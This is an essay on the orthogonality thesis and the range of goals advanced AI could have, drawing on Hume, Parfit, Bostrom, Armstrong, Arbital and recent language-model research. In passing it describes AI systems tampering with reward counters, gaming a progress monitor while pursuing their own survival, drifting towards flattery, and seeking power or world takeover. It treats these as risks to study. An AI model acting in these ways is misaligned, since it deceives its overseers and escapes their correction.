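# The range of possible goals of advanced intelligent systems, and how far humans can conceive them

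## What it means to speak of a range of possible goals

The range of possible goals of intelligent systems is a topic in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) that draws on evolutionary biology and on experiments with people and AI models. Human beings want fairly familiar things, such as food, company, the respect of others, and safety for their children. A machine with comparable or greater abilities might have other goals. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how different those goals could be, how different they will be in the systems that companies build, and whether people could understand them.

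### Goals, intelligence and utility

Suppose a woman learns carpentry because she needs a table, and her neighbour learns it because he enjoys working with wood. For him carpentry is a final goal, which he wants for its own sake. For her it is an instrumental goal, which she pursues to get the table. (She presumably wants the table for some further reason, such as eating with friends, and that chain of reasons ends somewhere, but for simplicity we can treat the table as her final goal.) Someone watching them buy saws and work in the workshop could not tell who had which goal. But if each of them were given a finished table, she would stop doing carpentry and he would continue.

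*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a long post from the AI company Anthropic, defines agency roughly as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. It adds that no definition of agency is well established. A thermostat switches the heating on below a set temperature but does not reason about consequences, so it is not an agent by this definition.

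"Intelligence" is used here in the narrow sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. By that standard, a woodworker who prefers sawdust to furniture is no less intelligent for it; his intelligence shows in how well he chooses timber and plans a joint. Some philosophers use "rationality" in a richer sense, which also requires an agent to have sensible ends. Bostrom sets that sense aside because he wants to know what different systems would do, and a system with foolish ends could still be very good at achieving them.

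*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Nor does the scientific community, which achieves what no single scientist could but is not unified enough to count as one intellect; Bostrom points out that nobody can have a conversation with it.

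A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory of choice has the agent weight each number by its probability and pick the action *a* with the highest total, its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over the possible outcomes *o*.

Suppose the woman's function assigns 1 to having a table and 0 to not having one. As a beginner, she has a 70 per cent chance of building one that stands up and a 95 per cent chance of getting a decent one second-hand. Building scores 0.7 and buying scores 0.95, so she buys. The neighbour's function counts hours at the workbench. Building takes forty hours and scores 40, while buying scores 0, so he builds. The two can agree on every fact and do the arithmetic equally well, yet still choose differently.

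### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The structure of the space of possible minds". The science writer Ball (2022) quotes the paper at length in *The Book of Minds* and presents it as a plea for more systematic thinking about a vague notion. Sloman began with the obvious differences between adults and infants, between humans, chimpanzees and mice, and between all of these and machines, which differ among themselves according to the programs they run. He wanted researchers to classify systems by what they can and cannot do, instead of looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without. He wrote that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy", and expected it to have a great deal of structure, with many gaps and "not two but many extremes". In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018)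 includes the animals of this planet, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build.

Bostrom describes humanity as a small cluster in this space. He compares Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, with Benny Hill, the English slapstick comedian, who seem to have nothing in common. He argues that the gap between them looks vast because people judge it against the differences among existing humans. An observer who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose. Under a microscope the brains would look even more alike, with the same layers of cortex, types of neuron and neurotransmitters.

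Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew the same picture as a map in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences. All humans fit into a tiny dot within a larger region of minds that people would still recognise as persons. That region lies within a far larger space of other possible minds. He suggests that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia. He therefore regards "What will AIs do?" as a trick question, because it treats AIs as one natural kind when they have little in common beyond not being human.

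This picture assumes, among other things, that a mind could be a computer program. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes this assumption explicit in *The Universe of Minds* (2014). He argues that if materialism is true, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible, so every mind corresponds to some program and every program to a whole number. He then proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking a mind whose favourite number is N, copying it with the favourite number changed to N+1, and repeating. The hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived look vanishingly few beside an infinite set. But minds that differ only in their favourite number could all want exactly the same things, so the number of possible minds doesn't show how varied their goals are.

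Another assumption concerns distance. Bostrom claims that Arendt and Hill are near neighbours "in terms of neural architecture, at least", and he concedes in a footnote that differences too small to see can have profound effects. For goals the concession matters a good deal. The two carpenters have almost identical brains and different final goals. Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, the world champion it played, had nothing alike inside and were both playing to win. Nearness in design and nearness in goals are different things, and Bostrom's comparison of brains supports the claim that human minds cluster much better than the claim that human goals do. (What it would even mean to measure the share of the space that human goals take up is a separate difficulty.)

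Finally, the map shows which minds could exist, but not how common they are. Yudkowsky considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim that at least one such mind has some property then has two to the trillionth power chances to be true, and a claim that all of them have it has as many chances to be false. This is a good reason to distrust claims about what "any intelligent being would" do. But we can't use this count to estimate how likely a particular laboratory is to produce a particular mind, because laboratories do not choose designs at random. Sloman's gaps are another reason for caution, since some combinations of features may not occur in any working mind.

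### How developers make a language model

Most current evidence about the goals of AI systems comes from language models, and several later arguments depend on how these models are made. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which takes in text and gives a probability for each possible continuation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of development. Developers first collect and filter an immense body of material, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, which lasts weeks or months, the network predicts what comes next in billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The result is a base model. It is more than a store of phrases, because stored phrases are not enough to predict text well. Marks and colleagues give the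 example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model cannot reliably continue without some method of multiplying. Likewise, a model needs some representation of a man's motives to continue a story in which a former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants.

Post-training then turns this predictor into a product. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and a character, the "Assistant", and adjust the weights to improve the Assistant's replies. They may train on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward replies that people prefer; in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics or programming. In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also describes a commercial pressure, since companies test versions on users and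 keep the ones that bring people back. Developers can describe and reward the behaviour they want, but they do not enter a final goal into the weights as a programmer enters a line of code, so they have to find out what the finished system pursues, if it pursues anything.

### Possible, likely and understandable goals

Three questions about goals are easy to confuse: whether a goal is possible, whether a system that somebody builds is likely to have it, and whether a human could understand it.

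A goal is possible if an AI with that goal could exist. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The goal is pointless by human standards but not contradictory. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, gives the contrasting example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which no agent could do, however capable. The orthogonality thesis claims only that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it was. The Arbital entry states that the thesis implies nothing about what a human researcher would want to build, and Bostrom notes that a possible combination may be hard to produce.

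How likely a system is to have a given goal depends on who builds it and by what method. Many companies have a reason to keep whichever version of a model their users like best, and Karpathy thinks this selection already pushes language models towards flattery. Both a system that wants its users' approval and one that wants to count sand are possible, but today's methods are much more likely to produce the first, since hardly anyone has a reason to want sand counted.

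A strange goal can also be easy to understand. Anyone can grasp what the sand-counter wants, and can even guess at some of its plans, such as finding a quicker way to count small objects. Arbital gives a harder case, an agent that wants a certain hash (a scrambled numerical fingerprint) of the quantum state of the universe to equal zero as often as possible. It offers this as an example of a goal too difficult to compute. A reader can follow the description, but nobody could picture a world in which this agent had done well, or look at two worlds and tell which one it would prefer. Yampolskiy goes further and argues that some minds must lie beyond full human understanding, since a human mind has a finite number of possible states and other minds could have vastly more. Even if he is right, the goals of such minds could still be understandable, since a mind too large for anyone to follow might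 want only paperclips.

### Systems without a single stable goal

So far each agent has had one goal and kept it, but a real carpenter can have several goals, and they can change. After a few weekends the woman may find that she likes the work and come to want it for its own sake, not just as a means. Yampolskiy lists further cases: minds with no final goals, minds whose goals change at random, and minds with many goals of different priority.

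With language models, it is not even obvious what would have the goals. Marks and colleagues hold that users deal mainly with the Assistant, a character that the model enacts much as an author writes a part, and that it makes sense to discuss the character's goals even if the underlying network has none. They describe a range of views about the network itself. On the "operating system" view, it is a neutral engine for simulating characters, and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has its own alien purposes and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the intermediate "router" view, it has at most a crude tendency to pick whichever character serves some end, such as keeping the user engaged.

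One experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide between these views. They gave the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user offers to toss a coin. Heads would mean a harmless problem about dice, a kind of task the model tends to choose; tails would mean writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The passage broke off just before the result. Although the model was completing the user's words, not the Assistant's, it continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The same leaning appeared across many variants, while the base model typically gave even odds. So the preferences affect more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations, taken together, strongly favour any of the views.

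A further difficulty is that a system's preferences may be inconsistent. Earlier research had given models a long series of forced choices between outcomes and concluded that stable values emerge as models grow. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested that conclusion and found significant incoherence even in the most capable models. Giving models time to reason reduced the incoherence, but greater capability alone did not seem to. By contrast, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that larger and more sophisticated models have become much more stable in their choices between gambles, and closer to valuing a bet at its average payoff. Its proposed explanation is that models increasingly just calculate expected utility, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. This would partly reconcile the two results, since a model can be consistent when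 a calculation determines the answer and still have no settled preference when none does.

Even a consistent ranking may not determine how a system behaves. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites research in which models' measured preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), the characters that current models enact also drift over long conversations and long stretches of independent work. The same paper expects some pressure against this drift, because long tasks reward systems that respond steadily to setbacks.

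*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to measure how far a system's failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. It splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has high bias, as it would if it were steadily pursuing a mistaken objective. If its wrong answers are scattered, it has high variance, and its failures look more like industrial accidents. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence". If bias² is 0.09 and variance is 0.03, the error-incoherence is a quarter. When that share is high, there may be no goal that explains the system's mistakes well, and "its goal" is at best a simple description that fits some of what the system does.

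## The view that high intelligence can serve almost any goal

Many people expect that a sufficiently clever machine would notice that counting sand is pointless and find something better to do. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom proposed in 2012, denies that it would have to. In his words, intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal axes are lines at right angles, like the two edges of a sheet of graph paper. Each point on the sheet stands for a logically possible agent, and moving along one axis doesn't require any movement along the other. (Goals have no natural order from low to high, so the graph is only an illustration.)

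Bostrom writes "more or less" because he allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated set of motives, or the processing power to act on them, and a goal that never affects an agent's decisions is hardly its goal. These limits apply to unintelligent systems, so they give no reason to expect very capable ones to have sensible goals. Among capable systems, a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

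### Hume on reason and desire

The idea behind the thesis is much older than computers. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought reasoning could work out abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and discover causes and effects. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. If he did not care about the debt or anything else that depended on the total, the arithmetic would not lead him to act.

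Hume also argued that reason cannot condemn a desire. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but desires and other passions do not represent anything. Being angry, he argued, is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. A desire is therefore unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or when someone chooses means that will not work. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't. Without such a mistake, Hume concluded, a person makes no error of reasoning even if he would "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He thought people resist this conclusion because some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason.

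Hume held that beliefs alone cannot change what an agent wants. If he is right, the orthogonality thesis survives the objection that a very intelligent agent would come to hold certain beliefs about what is good and would want different things as a result. But philosophers still dispute Hume's view, and Bostrom doesn't want to depend on it, so he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate an agent by themselves.

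Even if some beliefs can produce desires, an agent might have other desires that are stronger. A sand-counting agent might come to believe that it should help people and have some inclination to do so, yet always go back to the beach because its desire to count sand is overwhelming. An agent could also reach any level of intelligence without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Finally, someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire, and then a theory of how human beliefs produce desires would not apply to it.

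The appeal to stronger desires is the most convincing of these, since people often do what they believe they shouldn't. The missing beliefs are harder to reconcile with Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence, which includes general wisdom. If thoughtful humans can learn what is good, we would need some explanation of why a system that outperforms them in practically every field cannot. The alien system helps only if its builders could direct it towards any goal they liked, as Bostrom recognises, and that is close to what he wants to show. (Whether any beliefs motivate every agent that holds them is part of the dispute over moral realism.)

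### The man who does not care about Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) challenged Hume's followers with an imaginary man who cares about all his pains and pleasures except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar, so he has made none of the mistakes that Hume recognised. Parfit still calls him irrational, by which he means open to rational criticism, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

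Parfit objected to concern that stops at an arbitrary line. One of his other examples is a man who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further away. Parfit did not object to desires just because they were odd. He loved cold showers, and he thought wanting parsley on the moon was an excellent whim.

Bostrom uses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, without deciding whether Parfit is right to call him irrational. The man could be superb at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. If he lacks anything, it is some sensitivity to reasons that a fully rational agent would have. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if anyone who fully understood the moral facts would act on them, an agent might plan flawlessly and still lack the faculty needed to understand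 them.

This is fair as a point about definitions, but Parfit's man is a worse planner than he first appears. Parfit stipulates that on each Tuesday the man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. On Friday he books the operation for Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he tries to cancel it. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post about the philosopher Sharon Street's treatment of the case, describes the man's earlier and later selves as effectively at war. He might reason perfectly at every moment and still waste a lot of effort undoing his own arrangements.

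The conflict disappears if he stays indifferent on Tuesdays themselves. Street suggests that he might then bear the pain calmly, like a monk walking on hot coals, and would not be obviously irrational. The objection in the blog post is that a man this calm doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, so it makes sense for him to schedule his pain then. To isolate the strange preference, the post describes a machine that would make him fully experience intense suffering on a Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday. If he prefers this to moderate suffering on an actual Wednesday, his preference still seems irrational. But it stays the same all week, so he is a better example for Bostrom than Parfit's original man.

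### Armstrong's argument

Even if intelligence and good sense about ends are different things, some combinations of intelligence and goal may be impossible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a qualified version of the thesis that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. He concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent cannot keep the goal of being much less efficient and also stay highly efficient. Nor can it function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needs twenty years to check what the goal is. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals of unmanageable complexity, and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

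Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but in theory it would collect reward about as well as any agent could. The design works the same way whatever the reward is for, so he thinks it could pursue any measurable goal.

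However, Arbital points out that a computable relative of AIXI can have goals only about what reaches its senses, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to redesign it to pursue the goal of making huge diamonds in the outside world. If such a machine received its reward from a paperclip counter, it could do as well by tampering with the counter as by making paperclips. The example therefore shows that great intelligence could be used to maximize any signal, which is a narrower claim than that it could serve any goal. Armstrong's other ideal agent partly avoids the problem. It is a computer outside the universe that calculates the whole future and advises an obedient agent inside.

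Armstrong next considers agents that could exist in our universe. He imagines one of these impossible super-agents, with some goal G, designing the best machine for achieving G that the laws of physics allow. If it succeeds, a machine with goal G can exist, even though its designer can't. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies that such a machine can exist must accept several extraordinary claims: that no efficient machine could have goal G, that a designer with unlimited resources would fail to build one, that a human society would also fail after spending a million years and vast sums on the project, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one.

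These claims are less damaging than they sound because, as Armstrong acknowledges, most of them follow from the first. Someone who believes that no efficient agent can have goal G will agree that a million years of trying would not produce one, just as a million years of searching would not turn up a largest prime number. But one claim has some force of its own, which is that the sceptic must also believe that a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G. Armstrong thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature. People can apply great intelligence to almost anything if the reward or threat is large enough.

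It is less clear that such a society would have G as a final goal. Armstrong's informal test is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A society working under a threat passes this test while the threat lasts. But it would stop pursuing G once the threat ended, just as the woman who took up carpentry to get a table would stop once she had one. Armstrong needs a further argument to show that an agent could want G for its own sake.

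Armstrong thinks people could almost certainly build a human-level AI with any goal they can comprehend, and he describes several ways to do it. If a machine has a separate utility function, a programmer can replace it with another. Neural networks and humans have no such separate part, so he also considers other methods. A software copy of a human brain would have that person's goals, so any goal that a single human has ever had is available, and training could push it to further extremes. He also suggests turning instrumental goals into final ones. A person with a gun to his head will do almost anything, and the gun does not make him less intelligent. A designer could build a similar threat into a single program, with a capable part whose goal is to keep existing and a simple part that measures progress towards the chosen goal and erases the capable part if progress stops.

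This machine may fail to pursue G because its capable part needs only to make the measurements look good. The more intelligent that part is, the more ways it will find to do so, and the machine as a whole may then pursue its own survival instead. Armstrong suggests that if the capable part were anything like a human, it would soon adopt G as its own goal, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors. But that depends on a feature of human psychology that an artificial system might not share.

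For superhuman machines, Armstrong considers two ways the thesis might be false. Human-designed superintelligences might all end up with one of a small set of goals, which he calls "convergence", or they might be unable to have large categories of goals, which he calls "incompleteness". He argues against convergence on the grounds that designers with a goal G have every reason to stop their machine's goals from drifting. Convergence would require them to fail even if they foresaw the drift and did all they could to prevent it. He also quotes an online commenter who wondered how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. Even if designers often fail to give their machines the goals they intended, that is no reason to expect the machines to all end up with similar goals.

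Armstrong then imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone attaches an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI asks the Oracle what would result from each action it is considering, and takes the one that best serves G. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Armstrong adds that any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, so a sceptic has to explain why only systems with certain goals could have this ability.

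This is a good argument if people can build Oracles. But those who think high intelligence brings certain goals with it may doubt that anyone could build a superintelligent system without those goals, even one that only answers questions. The human-level AI might also fail to ask about the best plans, because it would have to think of them first.

Armstrong also suggests offering a benevolent superintelligence something wonderful tomorrow if it pursues G today, switching it off tonight, and starting a fresh copy in the morning. This would produce much progress towards G, but again from a system with a different goal. Armstrong calls such tricks weaker than his other arguments. He also admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker than his case against convergence, and that he hasn't proved the thesis for machines that humans could build.

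### The argument from hired work

The Arbital entry, which Yudkowsky edited with others, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that an agent that pursues paperclips exists among possible designs, because making paperclips is a manageable task. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, and that designing it is no harder than working out how to make paperclips. The strong form would be false if, for example, a paperclip-maker could keep its goal only by being not intelligent enough to notice how pointless the goal was. It would also be false if continuing to want paperclips, or building successors that want them, posed a special problem that kinder goals did not.

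*Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the thesis with an argument about hired work. Someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family will not stop on realising that the cubes are boring, unless there is another way to earn the money. To do the job well, the worker has to calculate which actions lead to the most cubes. Another mind could have the same calculations "hooked right into the action system", with no family to feed and no interest in money. It could also get full marks in an ethics exam, because it could calculate what humans consider good, but it would not act on the answer. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) reports that Yudkowsky made a similar argument about paperclips in 2013.

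A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let N be the number of cubes, and let *k* be the payment for each one. A worker who cares only about the money picks the action *a* with the highest value of

E(*k*N | *a*) = *k* × E(N | *a*),

where E(N | *a*) is the number of cubes to expect from that action. A mind that wants cubes for their own sake picks the action with the highest E(N | *a*). Since *k* is the same positive number throughout, the two rank every action in the same order. A real worker also wants sleep and evenings with the family, so the match is exact only if the pay outweighs everything else. This is presumably why Arbital's version has aliens who pay a million dollars, or even a galaxy's worth of resources, for every paperclip.

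One objection is that good planning takes more than a formula. A scientist has to choose which experiments to run and which problems to think about, and curiosity helps with those choices. A cube-maker without curiosity might ignore electromagnetism and fall behind. Arbital replies that if studying electromagnetism would lead to more cubes, a capable cube-maker could work that out at least as well as its critics can, and so could pursue science as an instrumental goal.

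This style of argument may also prove too much. Some possible mind might believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but we would expect it to be bad at engineering. The Arbital entry concedes that the number of possible minds supports the bad arithmetician about as well as it supports the paperclip-maker. The argument from hired work handles this objection better, because wanting cubes doesn't make a mind's predictions worse the way arithmetic errors do.

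The weakest step is the one from a plan to a stable agent. Hunger and love of family keep the hired worker at the job year after year. A mind without these motives needs something else to keep it acting on its calculations while it learns, repairs itself and builds successors. Defenders of the thesis answer that the mind would do this for itself, since it would expect fewer cubes if it came to want something else. A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that this shows only that agents will try to preserve their goals, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

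The same commenter gave the example of an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such an agent might pay a little for each exchange and end up poorer, with the same thing it started with. Defenders of the thesis exclude circular preferences, but the commenter suspected that high intelligence might rule out other goals too, for reasons nobody has discovered yet. Yudkowsky replied that the arguments about stability don't support circular preferences, and that excluding them still leaves both paperclip-makers and friendly AIs. His reply answers the example of circular preferences, but doesn't settle whether high intelligence might rule out other goals.

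In comments on the same entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways strong orthogonality might fail. An agent with many internal processes might have to work constantly to stop some of them from spreading at the expense of its overall goal, while a system whose only goal was to expand its own influence could avoid that effort. Alternatively, useful learning methods might by default aim at sensory signals, so that an agent would have to use a fixed share of its resources to redirect them towards anything in the outside world. Christiano still thought it very likely that an agent with an arbitrary goal could be at least half as efficient as any other, but he considered 99 per cent confidence far too high. He also thought human values were more likely than paperclips to be an exception, so he did not find the possible failures reassuring.

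A small loss of efficiency might not matter much in practice. Christiano imagined two projects competing to take over the world, with the more productive one winning. If a typical project is twice or half as productive as the median one, a project with a 5 per cent handicap still wins about 48 per cent of the time. The handicap would matter more in a longer contest, or one with more competitors.

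Researchers have tried to settle the question of stability mathematically by describing agents that keep their preferences when they rewrite themselves. According to Arbital, these designs work with any utility function, but as of early 2017 their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the propositions being considered. If a proposition of size n takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, size 3 takes 256 steps and size 6 takes about eighteen billion billion. Arbital argues that a sceptic must therefore believe that efficient versions are possible for kind goals but not for paperclips, and that nobody has given a reason to think so. This is good evidence for the weak form but weaker evidence for the strong form, because the difficulty of keeping a goal could still depend on the goal once a design is efficient enough to run.

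### From possible to likely

Critics complain that writers use the orthogonality thesis, which says that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, to conclude that such a system will probably have a strange one. The name encourages this mistake, since some people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" and so expect a system's intelligence to be no guide to its goals. But a goal can be possible and still very unlikely, as counting grains of sand is for a system trained with today's methods.

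Parts of the original papers could easily lead a reader to confuse which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible with which are likely. Armstrong opens with a list of brilliant scientists whose morals ranged from the humanitarian (Darwin) to the vindictive (Newton) and the murderous (Ted Kaczynski). These examples show that great intelligence can coexist with very different characters, but a hand-picked list can't show how often it does. His claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals is also ambiguous. It could mean that few combinations are impossible, which is what he argues for, or that intelligence is a poor guide to which goals are likely. Bostrom goes further when he writes that an AI that counts sand or makes paperclips would be easier to create than one with human-like values. The orthogonality thesis doesn't support this prediction about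 engineering. The prediction may be true where programmers write the goal themselves, since "count the grains" is shorter than any description of what people care about, but the developers of language models don't write in a final goal.

Defenders of the thesis reply that its purpose was only to answer people who think a clever machine must turn out to be good. In a note on an early draft, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong explains that he is arguing against the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality", and that he will have succeeded if people who hold that view have to give positive arguments for it. He also tells AI designers that the thesis is mainly a warning, since a particular team with particular methods will be aiming at a narrow range of goals. *If Anyone Builds It* states that the thesis implies nothing about how easy it is to give an AI one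 goal or another. Some writers do hold views of the kind the thesis was meant to answer. Armstrong cites one who starts from the view that every agent must respect other agents' freedom and well-being, and another who thinks that AIs will tend towards certain moralities.

This reply defends the original papers against most of the criticism, but it also limits what the thesis can show. Someone who expects AI systems to be safe because their developers train them carefully isn't relying on intelligence to make them good, so the thesis doesn't refute that view. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the suitably modest conclusion that high capability does not guarantee that a system will care about human welfare or dislike having power. So if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, developers should not be extremely confident, before they deploy a system,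 that it will be an exception. How confident they can be depends on what their training methods produce.

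## The view that reason or moral truth would narrow an intelligent agent's goals

Hume thought that reasoning could never give an agent a new final goal. Immanuel Kant thought that a more rational being would see more clearly what is right and be more strongly moved to do it. If Kant is right, a machine might start with the goal of making paperclips and abandon it once it became intelligent enough.

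### The argument from moral truth

The most direct version of this view relies on moral realism, on which some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. It has three premises:

1. There are moral truths, including truths about which goals are worth pursuing.
2. A superintelligence would discover these truths.
3. Any agent that fully grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it.

On this view, a superintelligence would pursue worthwhile goals. The essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends this view, though its author still gives the thesis about an even chance of being right.

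The essay supports its premise about discovery by arguing that reasoning is general. A machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and know that there cannot be married bachelors. A good reasoner works out such facts without seeing or touching them, and the essay argues that the same would be true of moral facts. Humans are the precedent, since evolution shaped their brains for having children, yet they came to do moral philosophy. We can easily imagine a genius who is right about everything else but denies evolution, but we would not expect a machine that reasons well in general to make such an error. The essay argues that a brilliant paperclip-maker is just as easy to imagine and just as unlikely.

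According to the essay, people overcome instincts such as disgust by thinking about them, and a machine built to want only paperclips might experience pleasure and realise that pleasure was more worth producing. Clever psychopaths seem to be a counterexample, but in the essay's view even they care about their own suffering. People also often fail to do what they know they should, but according to the essay a fully rational machine would not.

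Each premise has opponents. Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of what anyone values. Some realists accept the truths but doubt that intelligence is enough to find them. Reasoning can remove contradictions from a set of beliefs, but a machine that began with bad assumptions could end up with moral beliefs that are consistent and false. The comparison with mathematics doesn't help much here, because false beliefs about arithmetic would soon cause failures the machine could observe, such as a collapsed bridge, while false beliefs about ethics might never lead to a failed prediction. Followers of Hume deny the premise about motivation, because they think a machine could know that suffering is bad without caring about it.

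Moral internalism is the claim that moral judgements motivate those who make them. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower. Many internalists also hold a weaker version, in which other desires can outweigh moral motivation, or in which moral judgements motivate only psychologically normal agents, which a superintelligence might not be.

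Dung grants the strongest version of internalism and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. He considers people who write excellent ethics papers and give sound moral advice but have no inclination to act on it. Strong internalists do not usually deny that such people could exist. They say that a person like this who calls killing wrong isn't making a genuine moral judgement, because the person lacks the concept or is only reporting what others call wrong. A superintelligence might likewise announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that its announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting".

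His reply shows that "grasp" is ambiguous. If grasping a moral truth means being able to state, explain and apply it, a superintelligence would presumably grasp it but might not be moved. If it also means being moved, intelligence alone may not be enough to grasp it. A realist can answer that the unmoved machine is missing an insight, and that a mind superior to ours in every field would have it. But the realist then has to explain what the machine would be unable to do without that insight. Dung similarly holds that anyone who wants to refute the orthogonality thesis must show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

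The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, offers a partial account of this kind. He suggests that the capacities to respond to evidence and to ethically relevant facts may have a common root, citing cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, nobody could easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general problem-solving. Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. That is a good answer to the claim that clever machines will be good at ethics, if that is the only claim, but Railton is writing about responsiveness to ethically relevant facts, which seems to involve more than knowing them.

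Dung has better evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward that its developers specify. Developers can train a system to do this very well for almost any reward, as long as rewards are not too rare. Some game-playing systems have learned to score by moving in circles forever, and did so with great skill. But these systems are narrow, and Dung leaves open whether developers could also use almost any reward to train a system that handles a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

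### Whether education improves people's goals

In the blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis in practice cannot regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". On that view, education would only help people get what they already wanted, and it would be better to keep those with bad values ignorant. Aaronson believes that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and he credits it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women.

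He allows that a superintelligent paperclip-maker could exist, and notes that some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals to that degree. Since orthogonality implies a right angle, he proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. His main historical example is the Second World War, in which the more moral side attracted most of the great scientists, with Werner Heisenberg as one of the few exceptions. Dung also mentions this example when he sets out the case for a link between intelligence and moral thinking.

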